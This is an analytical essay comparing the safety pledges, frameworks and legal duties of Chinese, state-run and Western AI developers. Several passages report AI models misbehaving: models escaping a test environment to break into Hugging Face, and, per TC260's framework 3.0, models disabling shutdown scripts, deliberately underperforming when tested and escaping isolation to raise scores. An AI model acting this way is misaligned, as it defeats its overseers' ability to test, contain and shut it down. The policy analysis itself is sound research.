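# Safety Practice at Chinese, State-Run and Western Private AI Developers: A Comparison

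## The claim that new leaders would be less careful

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are Western private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build competing models, and some governments fund their own laboratories. All of these organisations have to decide how to handle models that could help a terrorist design a virus, or that might act in ways their operators never intended. They differ in what they promise, which tests they run and how much they publish. A common view is that the Western companies, whatever their faults, take the most care.

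That view matters a good deal in the debate among investors, economists and people who work on AI safety about what would happen if the enormous investment in American AI collapsed. Some campaigners would welcome a crash, because developers short of cash would build more slowly and politicians would find them easier to restrain. The essay *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts mixed effects if the boom in large language models (the technology behind chatbots) turned out to be a bubble. Researchers would probably have more time before AI matched human abilities across the board, but funders would leave the field and the public would come to regard warnings about AI as hype. Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, expects even less relief. He thinks the biggest developers would survive, since investors have mostly committed the money for the next few years of computing capacity, while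 advocates of safety policy would lose credibility. The newsletter Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* also predicts that a crash would make catastrophic risks harder to address.

These writers are mainly concerned with what a crash would do to Western developers and their critics. Another objection is that if a crash crippled the Western companies, developers elsewhere might take the lead and be less careful. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council makes a version of this argument in *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (War on the Rocks, 2025). In his scenario, a slump leaves chipmakers with unsold stock, they press Washington to relax its limits on exports to China, and Chinese developers use the chips to overtake their American rivals. He then points to the Communist Party's "devil-may-care safety record" on COVID-19 and the 2003 SARS outbreak.

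Anthropic makes a more general version of this claim, about developers in any country. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This reasoning has already changed what Anthropic promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company at first committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, and it justified its February 2026 rewrite mainly by this collective action problem. Anthropic has an interest in an argument for staying at the front, which is a reason to test the premise but does not refute it.

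Put in steps, the argument runs:

1. Western private companies lose their funding, and with it their lead.
2. Chinese developers, state-run developers or developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) take over.
3. These developers are less careful today than the Western private companies.
4. They would remain less careful once they led.
5. So the change of leader raises the risk from advanced AI.

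This conclusion covers only the change of leader, and a crash could have other effects. If it slowed everybody down, total risk might fall even with a careless developer in front. The argument also requires the new leader's models to be powerful enough to be dangerous. That requirement offers little reassurance now, because the models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are nearly as powerful as Anthropic's and OpenAI's and probably pose many of the same risks, according to Chan's 2026 *New York Times* essay, *China is scared of AI*.

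The evidence is mixed on whether the successors would take over. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China would withstand a crash better than its competitors, because its developers draw on state money as well as private capital and favour cheap, easy-to-adopt models. American companies, it argues, would raise prices and retreat towards premium customers and government contracts. The first crash has since come in China, however, which complicates this argument. AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) reported in late October that the STAR 50, a Shanghai index of AI and semiconductor leaders, had lost 40 per cent, or some $480 billion, in under four months. Analysts interviewed for the broadcaster CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* thought some Chinese firms would struggle to raise funds but expected government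 support to sustain the country's wider AI plans.

It is also uncertain how a slump would affect China's access to chips. Webster expects it to make them easier to obtain. Utkarsha Mahajan, a doctoral candidate writing in the Indian magazine The Week (2026), thinks it could make them harder to obtain if the hardware industry shrank to a few large, cautious suppliers. Studying how developers handle dangerous models cannot settle this question, so it seems best to assume that the lead would change hands and test the rest of the argument. If the new leaders are as careful as the companies they displace, or would become so, the argument fails even on the assumption most favourable to it.

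Evidence about how careful developers are today is not necessarily evidence about how careful they would be after the lead changed hands. A developer may be careless because it is behind. Chan reports that Chinese companies, which are short of computing power, believe rapid AI self-improvement is a long way off and are trying to move faster to close the gap. Both the belief and the hurry might change in a company that had taken the lead. Webster's reason for pessimism would still apply, because it rests on the habits of a ruling party. But his evidence comes from a government's handling of epidemics, and applying it to companies' handling of AI models requires further argument.

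### Who would take over

The claim that new leaders would be less careful groups Chinese, state-run and open-weight developers together, although these labels separately describe where a developer is based, who owns it, and whether outsiders can download its models.

Western private developers are privately controlled companies based in North America or Europe. Besides the three already named, they include Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. Chinese developers are companies based in mainland China, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent. Most are not state-owned. State-run developers are laboratories or companies, in any country, that a government owns, controls or mainly funds. ChinaTalk, a publication that covers Chinese technology, counts Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence among China's government or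 government-backed institutions. Both do safety research and train their own models.

A developer's control over misuse also depends on whether its model is open or closed, whoever the developer is. A model's weights are the numbers that its developer adjusts during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. It can screen those requests, cut off a customer who seems to be planning an attack, or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Techdirt's *When People Realize How Good The Latest Chinese Open Source Models Are* explains the attraction for users, who pay no fees, can configure the model as they like and need not send their data to anyone. But the developer cannot see what people do with their copies. A user can retrain a copy until it no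 longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall it.

In practice, openness and nationality tend to go together, which may be why people confuse them. *Why China's AI bubble is bursting*, in The Week, cites the *Financial Times* as saying that Western firms have concentrated on charging for access to their models, while Chinese laboratories are more willing to give their models away and charge for processing power.

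Three developers show that being Chinese, being state-run and releasing open weights are separate traits. DeepSeek is Chinese, private and open-weight. Mistral is Western and private, and has also released many of its models with open weights. Shanghai AI Laboratory is Chinese and state-backed. Suppose DeepSeek's models prove more dangerous than OpenAI's. If the reason is that anyone can download them, Mistral has the same problem, and the risk could rise if the lead moved from California to Paris. If the reason is Chinese regulation or a Chinese way of thinking about AI, one would expect to see signs of it at Shanghai AI Laboratory too. DeepSeek's models would not be evidence that state ownership is the cause, because the company is private.

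Ownership is the hardest of these labels to apply. Webster's War on the Rocks article cites Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges all organisations and citizens to assist national intelligence work, so a private Chinese company is less independent of the state than the word "private" might suggest. Western companies also have government ties. The Pentagon gave contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and Chatham House expects a crash to push American developers further towards defence work. A crash that gave others the lead could therefore also make Western private developers less independent of the state.

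Deliberate misuse is often raised alongside carelessness, but the two worries are better kept separate. Chatham House lists espionage, hidden backdoors and kill-switches among the dangers of a world that depends on Chinese AI. These may be good reasons to prefer a Western lead, but spying through a model is deliberate rather than careless, and a very careful developer could serve a government with bad aims.

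### What it means to be careful

People who describe AI developers as "careful" rely on at least six kinds of evidence. The first is what a developer promises, either in a joint pledge or in a safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities it tests for and what it does about dangerous results. The second is what the law requires of it. The third is the tests it runs, particularly dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help with serious harm or act outside human control. The fourth is what it publishes about those tests, usually in a system card, a document released with the model. The fifth is how the finished model behaves when outsiders test it, for instance how often it gives in to harmful requests. The sixth is what the developer does when it has a dangerous model and a commercial reason to release it.

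A developer can promise to work safely and still do badly when its models are tested. DeepSeek was among the Chinese companies that signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024, according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. The following September, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, reported that DeepSeek's models had weaker safety protections than closed American models, according to the summary that Techdirt quotes. The American testers compared an open Chinese developer with closed American ones, so the difference could come from the developers' nationality or from their openness.

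One kind of evidence about a developer's safety practice can be a poor guide to another. A developer that publishes no test results may have run no tests, or may have kept the results private. A developer can also publish a long system card for a model that any determined user can talk into misbehaving. A company that tests only because a regulator requires it has shown little about its own inclinations, but the legal duty may remain after its management or market position changes, which could matter more for the claim about future leaders. External gradings such as the AI Safety Index, from the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute, combine several of these kinds of evidence into one mark, which is convenient but hides where a developer is strong and where it is weak.

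### Careful about which risks

A developer may also guard against one danger and neglect another. Misuse is the risk that a person uses a model to do serious harm. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Here Anthropic is concerned about systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, above all inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with its successors' training or with evidence about their safety.

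Something of this sort happened on a smaller scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Hugging Face then used a Chinese model to work out what had happened. The incident does not fit a simple picture of careful Western companies and careless Chinese ones. It does not show the opposite either, because one incident cannot establish how often failures occur, and the public knows about this one because both companies disclosed it.

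Content harms, the remaining type, come from output that is illegal, abusive, misleading or bad for the people who read it. Chinese policymakers give these much more weight than their American counterparts. According to Chan, they worry about deepfakes of political leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, psychological dependence on chatbots, and harm to children. Chinese regulators use the term "content security" for preventing illegal, politically sensitive or socially harmful output. Chan finds less concern in China about AI as a threat to human existence, but he sees growing official attention to cyberattacks and runaway systems. President Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" in July 2026, and a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, later warned of an extreme form of it, citing the American incidents.

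Language makes the comparison harder. English speakers usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents and harmful behaviour by the system, from security, which means protection against attackers. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, and officials also use it for political security. The pledge that DeepSeek signed has *anquan* in its Chinese title and the phrase "AI safety and security" in its English version. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, saw the pledge as a sign that leading developers in China and the West largely agree that safeguards against catastrophic risks are needed.

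Alex Colville of the China Media Project disagrees. He notes that ten of the pledge's 17 signatories contributed to a 2025 Chinese standard that lists 31 main *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. He thinks the signatories probably understood the pledge the same way, with political security first. His evidence shows that the word can carry that meaning and that these companies knew it. It does not show that they leave out weapons or runaway systems, because the standard covers only what the regulator requires of public chatbots, and a company may test for other things too. A Chinese developer that reports good results on *anquan* may have tested for bomb recipes, remarks about Taiwan, or both, and readers have to check the test questions to find out.

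## What developers have promised

Most leading AI developers have signed at least one of two voluntary public pledges on safety. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, better known as the Seoul Commitments, at a summit in May 2024. That December, a group of Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer and Colville interpret that pledge's use of *anquan* very differently.

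The Chinese pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to China's industry ministry, helps run the alliance. Some of the pledge's wording is identical to the Seoul text, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks that text directly inspired the pledge.

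### Who signed

Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists all the best-known Western developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral), along with IBM, Cohere, Inflection AI, the Korean companies Samsung and Naver, and two Gulf developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory. Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and he does not think their absence necessarily meant a lack of interest.

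Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025 together with Nvidia and the Californian company Magic, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. That brought the number of signatories to 20. Signatories had promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris only three days later.

The Chinese pledge had 17 signatories at first. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists them by registered name, so DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest" and ByteDance is represented by its subsidiary Volcano Engine. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Ant signed, as did the state-owned telecoms groups China Mobile and China Telecom (the latter through its AI company). Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both pledges. Moonshot, whose models are among the strongest in China, is on neither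 list.

### The two texts compared

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By dedicated specialists, before each release or update |
| Risk thresholds | Levels at which severe risks would be intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines that the company sets |
| Safety teams | Assigned roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | A designated safety leader and specialised teams |
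| Data security | No separate clause | Defences against poisoned training data; encryption and access controls for user data |
| Infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Monitoring, regular penetration tests and a plan for incidents |
| Open-source releases | No separate clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Transparency | A published safety framework and public information on how the company applies it | Public information on safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks |
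| Refusal to deploy | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | No clause |

Both groups promise to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find out how they fail. The Seoul signatories promise to look for severe and novel threats. For large models, the Chinese signatories promise to give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as healthcare, education, finance and law. A company could keep the Chinese promise by checking that its model gives sound medical advice, without testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, though it may well test that too.

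The difference over thresholds matters more. A company that signed at Seoul promised to state in advance what level of risk it would consider intolerable, explain how it chose that level, and give examples of situations that would reach it. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has exceeded that level. A Chinese signatory promises to set "realistic" baselines (the Chinese phrase is closer to "baselines that suit actual needs"). It does not promise to publish them, and the text sets no consequence for missing them. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic had done lasting damage. If he is right, their omission reflects economic policy more than a judgement that the risks are small.

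The Chinese text is more demanding on data and infrastructure, and only it has a clause on open-source releases, which matters because many of its signatories publish their weights. But the clause commits them only to "appropriate" measures, which could mean anything from months of tests before an irreversible release to a paragraph in the licence. The Seoul text concentrates on protecting unreleased weights from theft, which matters less for a company that is about to publish them.

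The Seoul signatories promise more transparency, but they may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The Chinese text has no such exception for withholding information, but it also does not require publishing anything as specific as a framework.

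Only the Seoul signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. This is the strongest commitment in either pledge, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The opening of the text also allows companies' approaches to all eight numbered commitments, including this one, to "evolve", provided they announce the change and give their reasons. A signatory can therefore revise its promise to stop without clearly breaking the pledge.

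### What followed the Chinese pledge

CAICT asked its signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows the field. It pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and encouraged them to share how they evaluated risks. Concordia AI read this as a sign that CAICT was serious about carrying out the pledge.

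The results appeared on a CAICT website that July. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, counts 18 companies that disclosed 43 practices, covering team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. The number of signatories had risen to 22. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) names the newcomers as Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which make phones, network equipment or cybersecurity products. None is known for frontier models, so the increase added little coverage of frontier development, where it would matter most.

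Concordia AI found the disclosures "relatively generic", with little detail about any single company. They show that most signatories were willing to answer CAICT's request, but little about the quality of their work. CAICT seems to accept that company statements are not enough, since its report proposes follow-up tests, partly to verify what companies disclose.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, CAICT and several research institutions released CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes the framework as a second round of commitments from which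 some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent". On the opposing view, the industry alliance had only set out its plan for follow-up work, and nobody had yet asked companies to sign.

Neither account fits the document well. It contains seven promises in the same form as the 2024 ones, five of them unchanged, so it is more than a work plan. But it presents the association's members as its initiators, and the announcement names no company that signed or declined. CAICT said it would implement the text with "the signatory companies", apparently meaning those that had signed the first pledge, and its 2026 report gives no separate count of signatories for the new one. Concordia AI treats the new text simply as an update. There may never have been a separate list of signatories, so DeepSeek's absence from one is poor evidence about the company.

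In the revised text, the sixth commitment, on research, includes a new promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. The text does not define those scenarios, but at the same meeting the head of CAICT warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, so he, at least, probably had weapons in mind. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation. The drafters also removed a phrase from the 2024 version about assessing "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The revision is stronger on misuse but, if anything, vaguer on loss of control. It still contains no Seoul-style thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model.

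### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is supposed to turn a general promise into a procedure that staff can follow and outsiders can check. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the usual components include capability thresholds, security for the model's weights, safeguards on the deployed model, and conditions for halting deployment. These components depend on one another.

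Suppose a company worries that its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It first sets a risk tolerance, the highest probability it will accept of a harm of a given size, such as a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Nobody can measure this probability directly, so the company needs indicators that it can measure. It might gauge the danger by how often the model solves laboratory problems that normally require a specialist, and the protection by how often its safeguards stop skilled testers from extracting that help.

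The framework then links the two measurements. If the model solves more than half of the laboratory problems, the company cannot release it until the safeguards stop at least 99.9 per cent of the attempts. In the meantime, the company may also have to stop training if thieves could steal the weights.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, call the two measurements key risk indicators and key control indicators. They add that a company needs a model of how the harm would come about, since otherwise it has no reason to think that 99.9 per cent keeps the risk below its tolerance and 99 per cent does not. They also say it should set its thresholds with a margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly between tests.

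### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, what it does about them, and who inside the company is responsible.

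Scores were low, ranging from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, which means that much of the shortfall is not due to unsolved science. The gap between the best practice and the median was widest on governance, at 75 per cent against 20, where companies could borrow practices from other industries. On risk analysis, even the best practices added up to only 28 per cent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

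Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance. Instead of a figure like the one-in-100,000 in the invented example, the companies write that a risk must not be "severe" or must remain "acceptable". Without such a figure, an outsider can check whether the safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of attempts but cannot tell whether that is enough, and the company can lower the 99.9 per cent target without contradicting anything it has written.

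Other weaknesses are common among the twelve companies. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside a fixed list of risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. On loss of control, they mostly describe research they hope to do rather than protections. Most also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps, including a pause, and leave it unclear who would decide. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position resembling a chief risk officer.

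The benchmark behind these percentages comes from an earlier proposal by Campos and others, and Campos is also one of the scorers, so a company with a different idea of good risk management could reasonably object to it. The scorers accept that low marks may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent does not mean that it does a third of what it should, because the scorers graded documents, and a company might do far more or far less than its framework requires.

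### Which Chinese developers have a framework

In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at three leading Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Z.ai, an original signatory of the Seoul Commitments, had promised to publish one by February 2025. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that compliance with the commitments was patchy everywhere and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. The one well-documented Chinese framework comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote it with Concordia AI.

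The examples in CAICT's 2026 report are an indirect sign of the same gap. To illustrate that a company should set compliance rules for its products, the report cites Alibaba's rules on personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property. To illustrate that a company should decide how much frontier risk it will accept, it cites OpenAI. CAICT may have preferred a famous case, but a Chinese example would have been more natural in a report about Chinese industry practice.

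A company can have internal rules that it keeps private, and the July 2025 disclosures mention risk baselines. It can also take precautions case by case. A September 2026 briefing in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covers a staged release of GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model. If Z.ai staged the release for safety reasons, it did so without a published framework requiring it. However, outsiders cannot say in advance what would make Z.ai hold a model back, and if it did not hold one back, they could not show that it had broken a promise.

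### The retreat from promises to pause

Western companies have changed their published promises, so the promises count less in their favour. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The reviewers would probably judge harshly, because the institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI and several of them share its fears. But Stelling and her colleagues, who used a different method, had also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific, often with no clear justification.

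Anthropic is the most instructive case because its promise was unusually plain and it has explained why it abandoned it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0), Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies heavily on roadmaps for safety work and reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders may learn more from these documents than they knew before, but reporting a risk does not oblige the company to stop development.

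Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. If one developer paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development. By this reasoning, a pause makes sense for a company with a clear lead, because it can spend the time on safety and still be ahead afterwards, but a pause by any other company mostly gives influence to its rivals.

The argument has some force, since a company that discovers it has promised to make a useless sacrifice should probably say so. But the argument depends on the rivals being more dangerous. Anthropic would have to show this about the particular companies that would overtake it, which could be OpenAI or Google as easily as DeepSeek. There is also a problem if every company reasons this way. If three companies are roughly level, none has a significant lead, so none of them pauses, even if all three would prefer that they all did. Companies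 could avoid this by promising to pause if the others do, or by asking governments to require them all to pause.

Competitive reasoning also affects how some frameworks measure risk. Stelling and her colleagues found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released. If each company allows itself to add a little to the risk already on the market, each release raises the level from which the next company measures. After ten releases, the total risk may be higher than any of them would have accepted at the start, even though every company kept to its rule.

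A promise that a company can withdraw is weak evidence of what it will do when keeping it conflicts with its interests. The pledges to pause were easy to make while no model came near the thresholds, and companies softened them as the models grew more powerful. A company can also pause without having promised to. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

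Still, a public promise that is later withdrawn is more useful than no promise at all. Anthropic had to rewrite a public document and defend the change, and critics could compare the two versions. A Chinese company that lowers a "realistic" baseline it has never published avoids this scrutiny. The lack of reported reversals among Chinese developers therefore does not show that they keep their commitments more reliably, since they had made few that they could withdraw.

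State backing may make Chinese promises harder to abandon. CAICT answers to the industry ministry, and Singer thinks this gives the pledge particular weight with companies. Recommendations and a voluntary pledge that the same alliance produced in 2019 and 2020 also prepared the ground for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Western company answers mainly to its own board for a voluntary commitment, whereas a Chinese company may suspect that its commitment will later become regulation. That gives it a reason to comply, and perhaps also to promise as little as possible.

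If Western companies lost the lead, Anthropic would no longer meet its new condition for pausing, because it would have no lead to protect. The new leader would be the company best placed to pause. Of the likely Chinese candidates, only Z.ai has signed a pledge to hold back a model it cannot make safe, and it has not published the thresholds at which the pledge applies.

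## What the law and official standards require

Chinese developers look better on legal duties than on voluntary promises, which a developer can withdraw when they become inconvenient. Since August 2023, companies have had to satisfy the Chinese government before offering a chatbot to the public there, while American developers need no such permission at home. This could suggest that Chinese developers are more regulated and therefore more careful. The opposing view is that China's rules are mainly about political content and do little to prevent a catastrophe. Choosing between these views requires knowing what officials check before a launch.

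### From finished model to public launch

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and do not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

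Article 17 also requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if their service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any general chatbot. The company tests the model itself or pays another organisation to do so, then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and an account of its training data. Officials there read the documents and test the model with questions. If they are satisfied, they send the file to the national office for a final decision. The regulator gives each approved model a number and adds it to a public list.

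The Chinese term for this step, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but the filing works much like a licence because the company cannot properly launch without it. A business that builds an app on someone else's filed model completes a simpler registration. After the launch, the company must remove illegal output and adjust the model to prevent it from recurring. Officials can ask how the company trained the model and order it to correct or suspend the service.

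The duty to file therefore begins with a public service, which may be late, because a model could tamper with its developer's systems during training, before anyone needs to file. It is also unclear how far the duty applies to a company that only posts weights for others to download, because the document that sets out the assessment, translated by AGORA as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, is addressed to service providers. DeepSeek and Alibaba have to deal with the regulator anyway because they run their own chatbots, but a foreign user who downloads their weights is not using the service that officials examined.

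### The test behind the filing

The assessment follows TC260-003, a document released in early 2024 by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, the document gives companies clear criteria for the assessment in Article 17. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China turned it into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

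The "GB/T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks it as a recommended national standard rather than a mandatory one, which would be marked "GB". Companies are therefore not formally required to follow it. Few would want to ignore it, though, because they would then have to persuade the regulator that their models were safe by some other measure.

The 31 risks that Colville cites come from this standard, which sorts them into five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers from services that need to be dependable, such as those used in medicine. None of the 31 headings is about weapons of mass destruction or loss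 of control, although some questions about terrorism could come close to covering such weapons.

A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It needs two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer even though they sound sensitive, such as those about Chinese history or religious customs. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. The 2024 document sets the following marks.

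| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers across all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

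Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that the October 2023 draft also required companies to blacklist any source of training data with more than 5 per cent illegal or inappropriate content. A compliance guide by Tech Jack Solutions lists the same 5 per cent limit for the 2025 standard and the same minimum sizes for the main question bank and the keyword list.

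Suppose the company's chatbot gives acceptable answers to 930 of the 1,000 general questions (93 per cent), which is enough. It fails because it refuses only 282 of the 300 questions it should refuse (94 per cent), three fewer than required. The engineers make it more cautious, and it now refuses 294 of those questions, but it fails again because it also refuses too many of the 300 harmless questions, 21 (7 per cent). On the third attempt it refuses 288 of the questions it should refuse and 14 of the harmless ones, and passes.

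This test sets numerical thresholds that a company can fail to meet, and the limit on needless refusals prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot useless. But an average is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The score in the example would be 93 per cent whether all 70 unacceptable answers were errors about history or 20 of them were workable instructions for making a nerve agent. An official who happened to read those 20 would presumably object, but the score alone would not reveal them.

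The refusal rate has a similar weakness. If a model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests and each new wording is an independent attempt, a user who tries 20 wordings has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. A censor may be able to tolerate this, since the harm from forbidden remarks depends largely on how many people see them, but a person trying to make a weapon may need only one good answer.

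CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, writes in the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), that it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

### What the three governance frameworks cover

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers a much wider range of dangers. TC260 has published three versions, each during the national cybersecurity week in September. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* came out in 2024 and version 2.0 in 2025. Version 3.0 was published on 14 September 2026, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the official news agency, 新华网. The notice says that research institutes and companies helped draft version 3.0 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance.

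Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework briefly mentioned that AI could help malicious actors learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) think version 2.0 may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably involves knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. The drafters feared that terrorists could acquire such knowledge through models that look up information as they answer. They proposed keeping sensitive data on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. This measure is concrete but difficult to apply, because much of the relevant science is in ordinary textbooks. A model that can search may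 also find what its developer left out.

It is less clear how prominent weapons are in current Chinese policy. A column in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), finds that version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that worry Americans, plus many that do not. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that same month, under the heading "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", that the regulator was now concerned about biological risks. But the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named six AI risks in an article summarised in etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026). He listed political security first and cyberattacks second, and did not include biological weapons or loss of control.

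The treatment of loss of control has changed most. Version 1.0 described it as a distant possibility in which an AI became self-aware and escaped human control. Version 2.0 treated it as an engineering problem. It called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggested circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reported incidents. It says that some models had altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, while others had recognised that they were being tested and deliberately done worse, or had broken out of isolation into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface also questions whether people will still be able to foresee and control where recursive self-improvement leads, as AI systems speed up their own development. Most of these concerns would be familiar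 to American and European safety researchers.

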